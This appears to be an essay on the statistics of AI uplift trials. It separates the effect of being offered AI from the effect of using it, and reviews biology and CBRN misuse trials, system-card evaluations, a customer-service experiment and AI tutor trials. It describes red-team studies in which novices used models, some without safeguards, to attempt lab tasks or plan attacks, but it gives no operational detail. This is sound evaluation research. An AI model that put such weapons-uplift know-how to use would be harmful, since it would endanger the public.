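The average also leaves out amounts of use that nobody reached because of the offer. In the schooling example, compulsory attendance laws kept some men in school longer depending on when in the year they were born. Being born late in the year led at most about 2% of men to complete eleventh grade, and far fewer to complete higher grades. The estimate therefore mostly reflects the value of extra high school for men who would otherwise have left early, and is weak evidence about the value of college. A trial in which nobody used the AI for more than four hours would not show the effect of the hundredth hour, which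 a determined attacker might well reach.

Researchers can calculate the weights directly by comparing the share of people in each arm who reach each amount of use. Publishing the weights would help readers see which amounts the estimate covers. Marshall suggests that the intention-to-treat effect may be preferable if the benefit varies sharply with the amount of use, for example because AI is useless until someone has spent 20 hours with it.

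Another difficulty is that total use combines different activities. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) derives what an instrumental-variable estimate means when the treatment is a sum of components. Suppose each hour spent asking an AI for explanations adds 4 points, and each hour spent asking for finished answers costs 1 point. If the offer leads people to spend three hours on explanations and two on finished answers, the estimate is:

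(3 × 4 − 2 × 1) ÷ 5 = 2 points per hour

If people instead spend one hour on explanations and four on finished answers, the estimate is (1 × 4 − 4 × 1) ÷ 5 = 0. The model and the total hours are the same in both cases, so the effect of an hour of AI use depends on what people do with it.

### Skill in using AI

Two people can spend the same hours on the same activity and get very different results. In an essay published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the researchers behind the biology trial argues that the result of such a trial depends on how skilled people are with AI as well as on how much the model can do. It may take many of them a long time to work out how to use a model well. For example, 40% of participants never uploaded an image. Doing so might have helped with troubleshooting, though the researcher is not sure.

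*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) uses the term "AI interaction competence" for the skills and habits people need to use generative AI effectively, such as writing precise prompts and checking the output for accuracy, bias and relevance. Counting prompts or hours doesn't measure these skills, and skilled people may even use the AI less. For example, an unskilled person who gains 2 points per hour would gain 10 points in five hours, while a skilled person who gains 6 points per hour and needs only three hours would gain 18.

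Paskov and colleagues discussed uneven skill with 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in mid-2025. One concern is that participants' skill may not match that of the people a policy is about. Another is that skill may differ between the arms, which can happen by chance in a small trial. The median study that the interviewees described had only 110 participants.

Skill also changes over time. One interviewee said that repeating a study with the same people six months later would not give a clean comparison, because they would have become more familiar with LLMs. Uplift could therefore rise between two trials even if the model stayed the same.

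These are experienced researchers' judgements, and there is little direct evidence about how much skill matters in misuse trials. Hong and colleagues tested whether prior experience with LLMs changed the effect of AI access on the cell-culture task and found no clear sign that it did (p = 0.12). But according to the 2026 guidelines, testing for a difference in effects between groups takes about four times as many people as testing for the overall effect, so this trial could easily have missed a difference. Prior experience is also only a rough measure of skill.

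Participants described as novices can also differ in their skill with AI. Those in the trial by Zhang and colleagues were novices in biology, but some had experience with prompt engineering or evaluating language models. People new to both biology and AI might gain less from access than these participants did.

Interviewees suggested screening recruits for AI skill, balancing the arms on prior experience, giving everyone introductory training, or adjusting for skill in the analysis. Researchers should measure skill before randomisation, because by the end of a trial the AI arm has had weeks of practice and its skill is partly a result of assignment. They can then compare skilled people in the AI arm with equally skilled people in the internet arm. Even if skilled people gain more, training others might not produce the same gains, because people who are good with AI may also be better at learning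 or planning.

### Designs that set use instead of observing it

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by assigning the amount of use, or the training, themselves.

The crudest way to get people to use the AI is to require it, such as by telling everyone in the AI arm to consult it on every task. If people obey, the intention-to-treat effect is close to the effect of following that rule. But they can obey without trying, by pasting in a question and ignoring the answer. The rule also makes people use AI where something else would work better. Both arms of the biology trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so compulsory prompting might have wasted time they would otherwise have spent on videos. A real attacker could stop using an unhelpful chatbot, so a trial that requires use could understate the threat.

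A gentler option is *randomised encouragement*, in which everyone has access and a random half also get reminders or small payments for using the AI. Angrist and Imbens mention a study that used this design to estimate the effect of preparing for a graduate admissions test. Suppose reminders raise average AI use from two hours to three and the success rate from 23% to 26%. The average causal response is 3 percentage points per hour among people whose use increases because of the reminders.

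Encouragement keeps the trial fairly realistic, because people still decide for themselves when the AI is worth using. However, it usually changes behaviour only slightly, and detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power would take about 3,200 people per arm. Reminders that contained tips or made people work harder in general would violate the exclusion restriction. Both groups have AI, so the trial also needs a third, internet-only arm to measure uplift.

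To learn what skill adds, researchers can randomise training. Four arms keep the effect of training separate from the effect of access, as in this invented example:

| Success rate | Without AI training | With AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% | 12% |
| Internet and AI | 20% | 35% |

AI access adds 10 points without training and 23 points with it, so training increases the effect of access by 13 points. A two-arm trial that compared trained people with AI against untrained people without it would show a 25-point gain, but researchers could not tell where the gain came from.

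Randomly assigning participants to a training course is probably the most direct way to estimate the value of training, but it needs a large sample. Participants may also not pay attention, and then the trial measures the effect of *offering* training rather than the effect of learning the skills. The course may also be unrealistic. One written by experts might teach tricks that most attackers would never discover, while a short one might teach less than an attacker would learn from months of practice.

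Hong and colleagues gave both arms their four hours of LLM training before randomisation, which ensures a minimum level of familiarity without favouring either arm. With a practice period, researchers could also exclude unengaged people before assigning anyone, which keeps the arms comparable. But the result then applies only to people who have practised, and perhaps only to the more committed among them. Practice also shows people in the internet arm what an LLM could do for them, so they may be more tempted to cheat by using one.

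Longer practice would make participants more like a determined attacker, but models change quickly. Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running, according to the METR essay. If participants practised for six months, as one interviewee's remarks might suggest, they could become expert in a model that most people had stopped using.

Finally, a trial could include a *trained-user arm* of people who are skilled with AI but new to the task. If researchers recruit such people instead of training a random group, they also need an internet-only arm of similarly skilled people. Suppose skilled users succeed 45% of the time with AI and 20% without it, while ordinary participants succeed 25% of the time with AI and 10% without it. The uplift is 25 points for skilled users and 15 for ordinary participants. Of the 20-point gap between the two AI arms, 10 points reflect the skilled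 users' better performance without AI, so comparing only those arms would overstate the effect of skill with AI.

A trained-user arm is a poor guide to what a typical beginner would do today, since few beginners are that good with AI. It better shows what people might achieve after a few more years of practice, though it doesn't account for better models or tools. It would also make a trial more work to run. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and the METR essay argues that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

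## What misuse trials reported about access and use

In their biology trial, Hong and colleagues recorded in unusual detail how participants used AI. Readers can use that record to check how far the effects of access and use might differ in a real trial, and which of the two the published results describe.

### What access did in the biology trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They came in for 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks without technical instruction. They could use the AI only during these sessions, and the rules banned homework, so access meant having a chatbot available for at most 156 hours.

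The primary estimand was the difference between arms in the share of people who completed a core sequence of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and the production of a harmless virus. Under the treatment policy strategy, people who left early stayed in the analysis and counted as failing any task they had not finished. This is reasonable in a laboratory trial, since nobody could complete a task after leaving, but it means the results reflect perseverance as well as skill.

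Few people in either arm completed the core sequence (5.2% with AI and 6.6% without). The table shows the AI arm's success rate minus the internet arm's, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. It covers everyone in the trial and, separately, the *per-protocol set*, the 128 people who met the researchers' definition of following the plan.

| Outcome | All 153 people | Per-protocol set |
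|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | −1.6 (−11.5 to 8.2) |
| Pipetting | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 3.1 (−10.1 to 16.3) |
| Cell culture | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 17.2 (1.5 to 31.8) |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | −3.1 (−17.0 to 10.9) |
| Virus production | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 6.3 (−7.0 to 19.4) |
| RNA quantification | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 4.7 (−6.3 to 15.9) |

Access looked most useful for cell culture (68.8% success against 55.3%), which the AI arm also finished about six days sooner on average.

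Other results also suggested that access helped. The researchers divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. For 21 of the steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI arm. These steps are not independent, because an arm in which more people start a task will tend to lead at every later step too. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability that access helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

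Hong and colleagues used another statistical model to pool all five tasks and estimated that access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that effects above about 2.6 are unlikely. That limit applies to offering mid-2025 AI models to people like these participants and letting them use the models as much as they like. It isn't a limit on how large the effect of heavy, skilled use could be, and the researchers warn against treating their results as a worst case.

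### Who was in the per-protocol set

The per-protocol set sounds as if it might show the effect of using the AI properly, but its entry conditions had little to do with AI use. Participants had to do two things:

1. Attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions, or complete all five tasks before the trial ended.
2. Interact with their assigned resources at least once.

An LLM query, a web search or attending a training event each satisfied the second condition, so someone in the AI arm could qualify without sending a prompt. Someone who asked an LLM one question in June and then spent eight weeks watching videos would also qualify. The set mostly separates people by attendance.

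The rule also selects partly on the outcome, because people who completed all five tasks qualified even if they had missed sessions. This probably mattered little, since Hong and colleagues report that all 128 people in the set attended at least 35 sessions, so the exception may not have admitted anyone. Selecting on attendance is a bigger concern, because people whose work is going badly may stop attending.

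In this set, 51 of 64 people in the AI arm (79.7%) succeeded at cell culture, compared with 40 of 64 in the internet arm (62.5%). Subtracting these figures from those for the whole trial shows how the excluded people did:

| | AI arm | Internet arm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 53 of 77 succeeded | 42 of 76 succeeded |
| Per-protocol set | 51 of 64 | 40 of 64 |
| Excluded people | 2 of 13 | 2 of 12 |

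Nearly all the excluded people failed, whichever arm they were in. People who would fail with or without access dilute the difference between the arms in the same way as never-users do. The excluded people made up about 16% of the trial, and removing a group like this would by itself raise the difference from 13.6 points to about 16 (13.6 ÷ 0.84). That accounts for most of the increase to 17.2 points, and it doesn't depend on anyone having used the AI more.

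The p-value for the cell-culture result also fell from 0.059 to 0.025, below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both figures come from one-sided tests, which look only for a benefit of AI, and two-sided tests would give p-values roughly twice as large. The researchers also tested four separate tasks as secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. They argue that adjusting would be too conservative because each task reflects a distinct skill, but a simple correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125. The result is therefore suggestive at best. Similar numbers of people left each arm, which is reassuring, but a per-protocol comparison requires that the same kinds of people left, and similar numbers don't show this.

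### How much could non-use explain?

The two people in the AI arm who never used the models both withdrew within 48 hours of the start, so no one in that arm worked through the full eight weeks without using them.

AI use in the internet arm is less certain because the figures come from an exit survey. Sixty-five people said they had never used an AI tool during the study, two said they had used one once, and two said they had used one occasionally, in no more than a quarter of sessions. The other seven gave no answer. Some had withdrawn consent, and the researchers had lost contact with others.

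Dividing the 13.6-point difference in cell culture by the difference in take-up gives a complier effect that depends on who in the internet arm used AI:

| Users in the internet arm | Difference in take-up | Estimated complier effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 97 points | 14 points |
| The four who reported use | 92 points | 15 points |
| Those four and the seven who gave no answer | 83 points | 16 points |

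Assuming the worst about the missing answers, as in the last row, adds only about 3 points. The statistical uncertainty is much larger, since the confidence interval for the effect of access is 30 points wide. These calculations also count a single prompt as use in both arms, and people who used AI once against the rules may have gained much less from it than people who had it every day.

Rescaling changes the difference for the core sequence from −1.4 points to −1.5, so participants who never used AI account for very little of the trial's disappointing results for AI.

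Light or unskilled use could explain more. Total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million, and the table counts anyone who used more than zero tokens as a user.

In the AI arm, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to OpenAI's or Google's models. Some of them may have sent images to Anthropic's Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all tokens, but the researchers could not tell because the Claude data did not include files.

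### Did heavier users do better?

In the AI arm, Hong and colleagues compared participants' average tokens per session with their success at cell culture. Each additional standard deviation of use (a measure of how widely use varied) multiplied the odds of success (successes per failure) by an estimated 1.39. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with both lower odds and more than doubled odds. The researchers write more definitely that participants who used LLMs more did not perform better, and they take this as evidence against a simple relationship between the amount of use and success.

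If someone with average use had the arm's overall success rate of 69%, the estimate implies a rate of about 75% for someone who used one standard deviation more. The ends of the interval imply rates of 61% and 86%. Heavier users did somewhat better in this sample, but the data are compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large advantage.

Given the width of the interval, the true odds ratio would have had to be about 2.6 for the analysis to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant association. That is a rise in the success rate from 69% to about 85% for one standard deviation of extra use. The analysis would have been more likely to miss a smaller association.

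In the same trial, participants' scores on a nonverbal reasoning test were clearly associated with success at cell culture. Across both arms, each additional standard deviation on the test multiplied the odds of success by 1.91. In the AI arm alone, the estimate was almost the same, at 1.84, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.075). The AI arm was too small to confirm that reasoning ability matters, so it was also too small to rule out an effect of the amount of AI use.

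The result for image uploads was similar, with an odds ratio of 0.95 and an interval from 0.59 to 1.52. This interval rules out only a very strong association, and the missing images from Claude add further uncertainty. Participants who reported more experience with LLMs before the trial tended to benefit less from access, but this could easily be due to chance.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the results on intensity of use. The researchers planned most of their subgroup analyses before they knew which arm each participant was in, but not the intensity analyses, which they ran only for cell culture because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. And since participants chose how much to use the AI, even a precise association would not show what heavy use causes.

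The researchers suggest that people may need more prompting skill than participants had from the four-hour training or from practice during the trial. This explanation does not assume that heavy use is useless. Participants could get step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled to get correct answers for molecular cloning. The AI arm's belief that the models were helping also declined between weeks 2 and 8. These results are consistent with nearly complete take-up and a modest benefit from typical use, but the benefit of expert use remains unknown.

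### How other trials defined and recorded use

Three other trials published enough detail to compare. Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, tested novices on computer-based biology tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026), describes a trial in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans.

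| Trial | What the AI arm received | Time available | Records of AI use | Analysis of results by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Free choice of models from three companies | 39 four-hour sessions | Prompts, tokens, images and active time | Tokens and images, for one task |
| Zhang and colleagues | Encouragement to use any of several models | Up to 13 hours per task | Queries, and reports from a research tool | Deference to the AI's suggestions |
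| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | ChatGPT o1, encouragement to use its research mode, and help when stuck | About three days per attempt | Observation, with no published counts | None |
| Gupta and colleagues | An unreleased Amazon model | Six hours to write a plan or four to revise one | Conversations and prompts | None |

Unlike the biology trial, two of the others encouraged use, so they estimate the effect of access plus encouragement, which should be closer to the effect of use. Encouragement from a nearby researcher may also lead people to use AI in ways they would not have thought of alone.

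### The Scale AI and SecureBio trial

Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects than Hong and colleagues did, including an odds ratio of 4.16. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. Any adjustment for incomplete take-up should start from 3.4, because the dilution formula applies to success rates, not odds. At 80% take-up, the ratio among compliers would be about 4, whereas adjusting the odds ratio would give about 5.

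Not all of the study was randomised. Forty-seven people with scientific or technical backgrounds were each randomly assigned to one condition for their tasks. The other ten, who had no such background, alternated between working with and without AI from one task to the next. This has the advantage of comparing people with themselves, but what they learn from AI on one task can help them on a later task without it, so the results without AI can include some of its benefit.

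The researchers logged every query on their own platform except those to Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports. Participants handed in those reports separately. They used Deep Research on 37.5% of the tasks they did with AI access. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of all messages, and only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which came out halfway through the trial. These figures show which models people preferred, but not how use varied between individuals or how many tasks people did without any AI.

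An analysis of participants' written responses, which gives a rough indication of take-up, found that 93.5% of participants with AI access used it for research and 80.5% asked it for direct answers. The researchers present these as shares of participants, but the percentages match fractions of 77, and only 57 people took part. Some people were probably counted more than once, perhaps because they worked on several sets of tasks. Still, nearly everyone with access seems to have used the AI at some point, so complete non-use is unlikely to have hidden much of the effect.

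Poor use may have hidden more. Models working alone often beat the people using them:

| Test | Models alone | Novices with AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49% | 25% |
| LAB-Bench, on practical biology research | 61% | 42% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, on very hard academic questions | 21% for the best model | 28% |

On the molecular biology test, people would apparently have nearly doubled their scores by giving the question to a good model and copying its answer. This is some of the clearest evidence that access and skilled use can have very different effects. The comparison wasn't randomised, though, and on Humanity's Last Exam people added something the models lacked.

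Participants who deferred more to the AI tended to do better, which fits this explanation. But participants chose how much to defer, and they may have deferred most on questions where the AI's answer was obviously good.

The trial also has a more promising way to study how much use matters. Participants in both groups submitted their best guess every 30 minutes, so the researchers could compare the groups after half an hour, an hour and so on. With AI access, scores on most tests improved as people kept working, while scores without it barely changed. Each comparison includes everyone who has had access for that long, however heavily they used the AI. But people could stop when they felt they were no longer making progress, so unless the analysis carries forward their final answers, the later checkpoints compare only the people who kept going.

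It is also uncertain whether people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers told them to avoid Google's AI-written summaries by switching to a different search tab, and checked for queries on the study's own platform. They could not rule out chatbot use elsewhere, but considered it unlikely because most of those doing the written tasks worked in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for good answers.

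### The Los Alamos pilot

In the Los Alamos pilot, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed a three-day laboratory task on the first attempt, as did one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three with only the internet had completed it. Even if the AI had no effect, a first-attempt difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about half the time.

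When participants in the pilot got stuck, an expert offered to help, for example by working with them on another prompt. The pilot therefore compared AI plus some expert help with the internet plus some expert help. Coaching on prompts could only benefit the AI arm, and it offered participants a little training in AI use when they needed it, which a lone attacker would not usually have. The expert help may also have prevented some failures in the internet arm, which would make the AI look less useful.

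The researchers argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and success is hard to measure. They would prefer detailed observation of how people use AI, which can reveal problems that a prompt count would record simply as use. In an earlier version of the pilot, a model that could see and speak kept telling participants to press a red button on equipment that had none. Participants who used the text-based o1 complained that its long answers slowed them down.

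But a comparison of randomised groups can still be meaningful when people vary, and that variation is a reason to run larger trials. Detailed observation also works best alongside numbers. The researchers recommend recording participants' prompts where possible, yet their report includes no counts of prompts or hours. They could have published a short usage history for each participant in the AI arm, since there were only five. Readers could then have seen whether the two who failed at first had asked the AI for less help or followed bad advice.

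### Amazon's trial

Gupta and colleagues estimated two effects of access. The first, *generative uplift*, is the difference between plans that one group wrote with the AI from the start and plans that two other groups wrote with only a search engine. The second, *revisionist uplift*, is the change in scores after one of the search-engine groups returned for a second day to improve its plans with the AI.

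Revisionist uplift is the less trustworthy of the two effects, because people who revised their plans got four more hours to work as well as the AI. Nobody spent a second day revising without AI, so revisionist uplift includes whatever people would have gained from the extra time and a fresh look. A group that revised with only a search engine would have separated those gains from the effect of the AI. Gupta and colleagues partly guard against this problem by requiring both kinds of uplift before they call an effect "material", and they found material uplift only for radiological attacks. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the researchers tested it again.

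The researchers write that people without the model "instead" had access to public tools, so it is unclear whether the AI group could also search the web. If it could not, the trial compared AI with the internet rather than comparing AI plus the internet with the internet alone. The researchers classify the study as a randomised trial and say they tried to balance the groups on prior experience with LLMs, but they don't describe how they randomised people.

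The usage data suggest that almost everyone used the AI. Participants had 6,829 conversations with the model while working on 353 plans, or about 19 per plan on average. Depending on the type of attack, between 96% and 98% of these plans involved at least one conversation in which the model gave technical instructions. Even if the participants who wrote the other plans ignored the AI completely, non-use would have reduced the average effect by at most about 4%.

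This measure reflects contact with the AI more than reliance on it. The researchers identified technical instructions by keyword search, and a single reply containing one word from each of two lists was enough to count. They did not publish how conversations varied between people or compare results by amount of use. With so many logged conversations, they could at least have reported the median and range.

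The researchers took unusual care to hide AI use from the experts who graded the plans. Staff removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" before grading. This protects the comparison between the groups, but it also makes logs essential for studying use, because the finished plans no longer show where the AI contributed.

### Earlier trials and Anthropic's system cards

The first controlled trials, several of which Gupta and colleagues summarise, came out in 2024. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without an LLM and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their plans (p = 0.64). OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students with and without GPT-4 and found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Models were far weaker then, so these results are now mostly of historical interest. Use is also harder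 to define in RAND's trial than in trials of individuals, because a team might count as using the AI when only one member does.

Anthropic has run several smaller trials and reports them in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people in Anthropic's 2025 trial had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude without its safeguards. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans.

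Gupta and colleagues report that access to Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 2.53 and access to Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.70. Zhang and colleagues note that the Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to that model.

In groups this small, a few people's behaviour can noticeably change the ratio. If two of ten people with access to Opus 4 had ignored it and scored the same as the internet group, the ratio for the other eight would be about 2.9 (1 + 1.53 ÷ 0.8), compared with 2.53 for all ten. The Future of Life Institute's description covers the time limit, the groups and the grading, but not how much anyone used Claude, so readers cannot tell whether an adjustment like this is necessary.

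Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview included two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biological scenarios. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's risk evaluations, reports that people working with Mythos Preview in the virology trial averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for those with Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed.

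These error counts compare access to one model with access to another, which is a different estimand from uplift over internet access alone. They still combine the quality of the model with how people used it. A better model may give better answers to the same questions, but may also lead people to ask more questions or trust the answers more. Logs of prompts and time spent would help show how much of the improvement came with a change in behaviour.

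By September 2026, Anthropic's conclusions about novices no longer depended on finding a clear effect in each new trial. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but cannot yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The card covers human-run and automated evaluations of biological and chemical risk.

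MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* encourages Anthropic to expand the human-run evaluations and develop new tests of expert-level risk. The reviewers note that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people who have basic training, so its assessment now focuses on whether AI can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. Usage data from novices may be a poor guide to that question, because experts can recognise wrong answers and ask more precise questions, and may ignore AI on tasks they already know how to do.

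The same system card lists four capability tests for hacking: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. These tests measure what the model can do and don't compare people with and without access to it, so there is no take-up to record. They may be more informative about an attacker who hands the whole job to an AI agent than about one who occasionally asks a chatbot for advice.

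## Workplace and school trials that estimated both effects

Misuse trials have mostly reported the effect of access but not the effect of use. Some trials in offices and schools report both. These trials also tend to be larger than misuse trials, and workplace and classroom software often records when people used the AI.

### Alibaba's customer-service experiment

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. Taobao's human customer-service agents deal with refunds, exchanges and deliveries by text chat, often in two or three chats at once. In early 2024, Alibaba randomly chose 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new agents and gave them an AI assistant for four weeks. At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send this text with one click, edit it first,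 or ignore it.

The researchers counted an agent as using the AI in a chat if the agent sent any of its text, edited or not. They calculated the share of chats in which each agent used the AI each day, which averaged 28.7% among agents with access. About 18% of these agents never used the assistant, and 6% used it in every chat.

Ni and colleagues estimated the effect of access by comparing how each arm's results changed from the four weeks before the trial. They estimated the effect of use by treating random access as an instrumental variable for the usage rate. Access raised that rate by 25.4 percentage points, so they in effect divided each effect of access by 0.254. For customer ratings, they divided by 0.228 because fewer agents received ratings each day.

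| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of using AI in every chat instead of none |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −8.2% | −32.3% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.2% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No change | No change |

The effects of use are about four times as large as the effects of access. The reported 32.3% reduction in time is slightly too high because the researchers estimated changes in time on a logarithmic scale and read the results as percentages. The actual reduction is about 28%.

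The estimates in the right-hand column also rely on a large extrapolation. Few agents used the assistant in every chat, so these estimates assume that AI would help as much in chats where agents ignored it as in chats where they used it. Agents were slightly more likely to send a suggestion when it matched the customer's problem, so using AI in every chat might help less than estimated.

Ni and colleagues check their results by multiplying the effect of use by the usage rate within groups of agents, which gives roughly the effect of access. They had calculated the effect of use from the effect of access, so this match is not independent evidence for the effect of use.

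### How well do the assumptions hold at Alibaba?

Several of the assumptions needed to estimate the effect of use are easy to defend here. Alibaba assigned access at random, and the two arms were similar on 24 characteristics before the trial. Access clearly changed use. Agents in the comparison arm could not open the assistant, so there were no defiers and no always-users of this tool. However, 84% of Taobao's official agents worked from home, where some could have consulted another chatbot without the researchers knowing.

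The exclusion restriction is harder to defend. The researchers point out that suggestions appeared in a separate box and left the rest of the chat screen unchanged. But an agent could read a suggestion, learn from it and type their own reply. The data would record no AI use in that chat even though the AI had helped.

Ni and colleagues tested the assumption by looking for effects on agents who had access but never used the assistant. They found no statistically significant effects and took this as support. The support is fairly good for the time needed to identify a problem, which increased by an estimated 1% for these agents, compared with an 8.2% reduction for everyone with access.

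We can learn very little from the test about customer ratings. The estimated effect on agents who never used the assistant was 0.039 points, almost the same as the 0.042 points for everyone with access. The 95% confidence interval for the never-users runs from about −0.02 to 0.10, so the data are compatible with either no direct effect of access or one large enough to explain the whole improvement. The test also compares never-users with the entire comparison arm, not only with the agents in that arm who would never have used the assistant.

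The researchers note that agents worked independently, but they do not list the absence of interference as a condition. Agents drew customers from a shared queue, so faster work in one arm could have slightly changed the workload in the other.

### Did the AI harm the best agents?

Access appeared to raise ratings by 0.81 points among the fifth of agents rated lowest before the trial, and to lower them by 0.28 points among the top fifth. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted how top agents switched between chats.

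Regression to the mean may explain part of this pattern. Agents with unusually low ratings one month tend to improve the next, and those with high ratings tend to slip. Comparing each group with similarly rated agents in the other arm would remove the problem, but the published tables list adjustments for individual agents and days, and none for each group's trend. In the AI arm, the lowest group's average rating rose by 0.80 points between the two periods, almost exactly the effect that the researchers attribute to AI. If their estimate is right, almost none of that rise was regression to the mean.

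If the differences between groups are real, they also change the overall estimate of the effect of use. The lowest-rated agents used AI in 39% of their chats and the highest-rated in 18%, so the lowest-rated count for more in that estimate.

### Two trials of AI tutors

Two school trials reported in 2026 had very different results. In Tennessee, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khan Academy's maths practice software together with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints and questions but not answers. In Sierra Leone, *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) tested lessons in which pupils worked in pairs with the Gemini model. Effects are in standard deviations (SD) of test scores.

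| | Tennessee | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Below grade level, in 18 schools | Ordinary classes, in 12 schools |
| Random assignment | 53 grades within schools | 48 classrooms |
| Length | Two school years | About eight weeks |
| Comparison arm | Usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software | Usual lessons |
| Who started the AI conversation | Mostly the pupil | The teacher, with prepared prompts |
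| Measure of AI use | Messages to the tutor | Hours of AI lessons attended |
| Take-up | 96% sent at least one message | 69% reached the requested 12 hours |
| Effect of access | 0.062 SD a year, or 0.084 in the second year | 0.258 SD |
| Rescaled effect | 0.142 SD for taking part throughout the second year | 0.380 SD for reaching 12 hours |

Neither rescaled effect is a good estimate of the effect of using AI.

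In the Tennessee trial, pupils counted as taking part if they were enrolled in the remedial class. Pupils left the class when their scores improved, so by the last term about 40% of those assigned to it had left. Oreopoulos and Low estimated the effect of a year in the class, with both the software and the tutor, by dividing the effect of assignment by the share of pupils still enrolled. They warn that this estimate is too high if pupils keep some benefit after leaving.

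Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, says in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wants to "anchor on" the 0.14 figure. That figure is a reasonable choice for a school that wants to know what a full year of the programme might achieve, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI.

Dividing the effect of assignment by AI use would not isolate the effect of the AI either, because pupils assigned to the programme also did about 30 minutes more practice a week on Khan Academy, which could raise their scores without any AI. When Oreopoulos and Low divided the effect by the number of AI chats, they got 0.040 SD per weekly chat, which they consider an implausible effect for a conversation.

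The 12-hour threshold inflates the Sierra Leone estimate of 0.380 SD because it counts pupils who attended ten hours of AI lessons as untreated. Google's per-hour estimate of 0.016 SD implies a gain of about 0.19 SD from 12 hours, half the published figure. The AI classrooms averaged about 15 hours, and their overall gain was 0.258 SD.

### How much did the pupils use AI?

The Tennessee records show that a figure like 96% can mean little. Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 pupils' second-year messages to their exercises. The median pupil messaged the tutor on a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were short answers to the tutor's questions or clicks on suggested prompts.

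Low use is common when pupils have to take the initiative. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although schools expected two 30-minute sessions.

The two trials measured different things, which may be why use seems much heavier in the Sierra Leone trial. Google took hours from attendance records, and a pupil who sat beside a partner while the partner typed got full credit. If pupils sent half of the 113,344 messages they exchanged with Gemini, each pupil sent about eight a week. Tennessee pupils averaged 1.7 chats a week with about four messages per chat, or roughly seven messages a week.

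By this rough count, the average pupil in each trial typed about the same amount. Pupils in Sierra Leone also followed their partner's messages, and a teacher led a discussion afterwards, so they may have got more from each message. In Tennessee, a few heavy users raised the average.

### Does the contrast show an effect of use?

The two trials can't show that AI tutoring works when pupils use it and fails when they don't, because the trials differed in nearly everything besides use. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned each AI lesson, and pupils worked in pairs on devices that the comparison classes did not use for these lessons. Google trained teachers in both arms, so a difference in training can't explain the effect, but the trial still measured the effect of the whole lesson format rather than of the AI alone.

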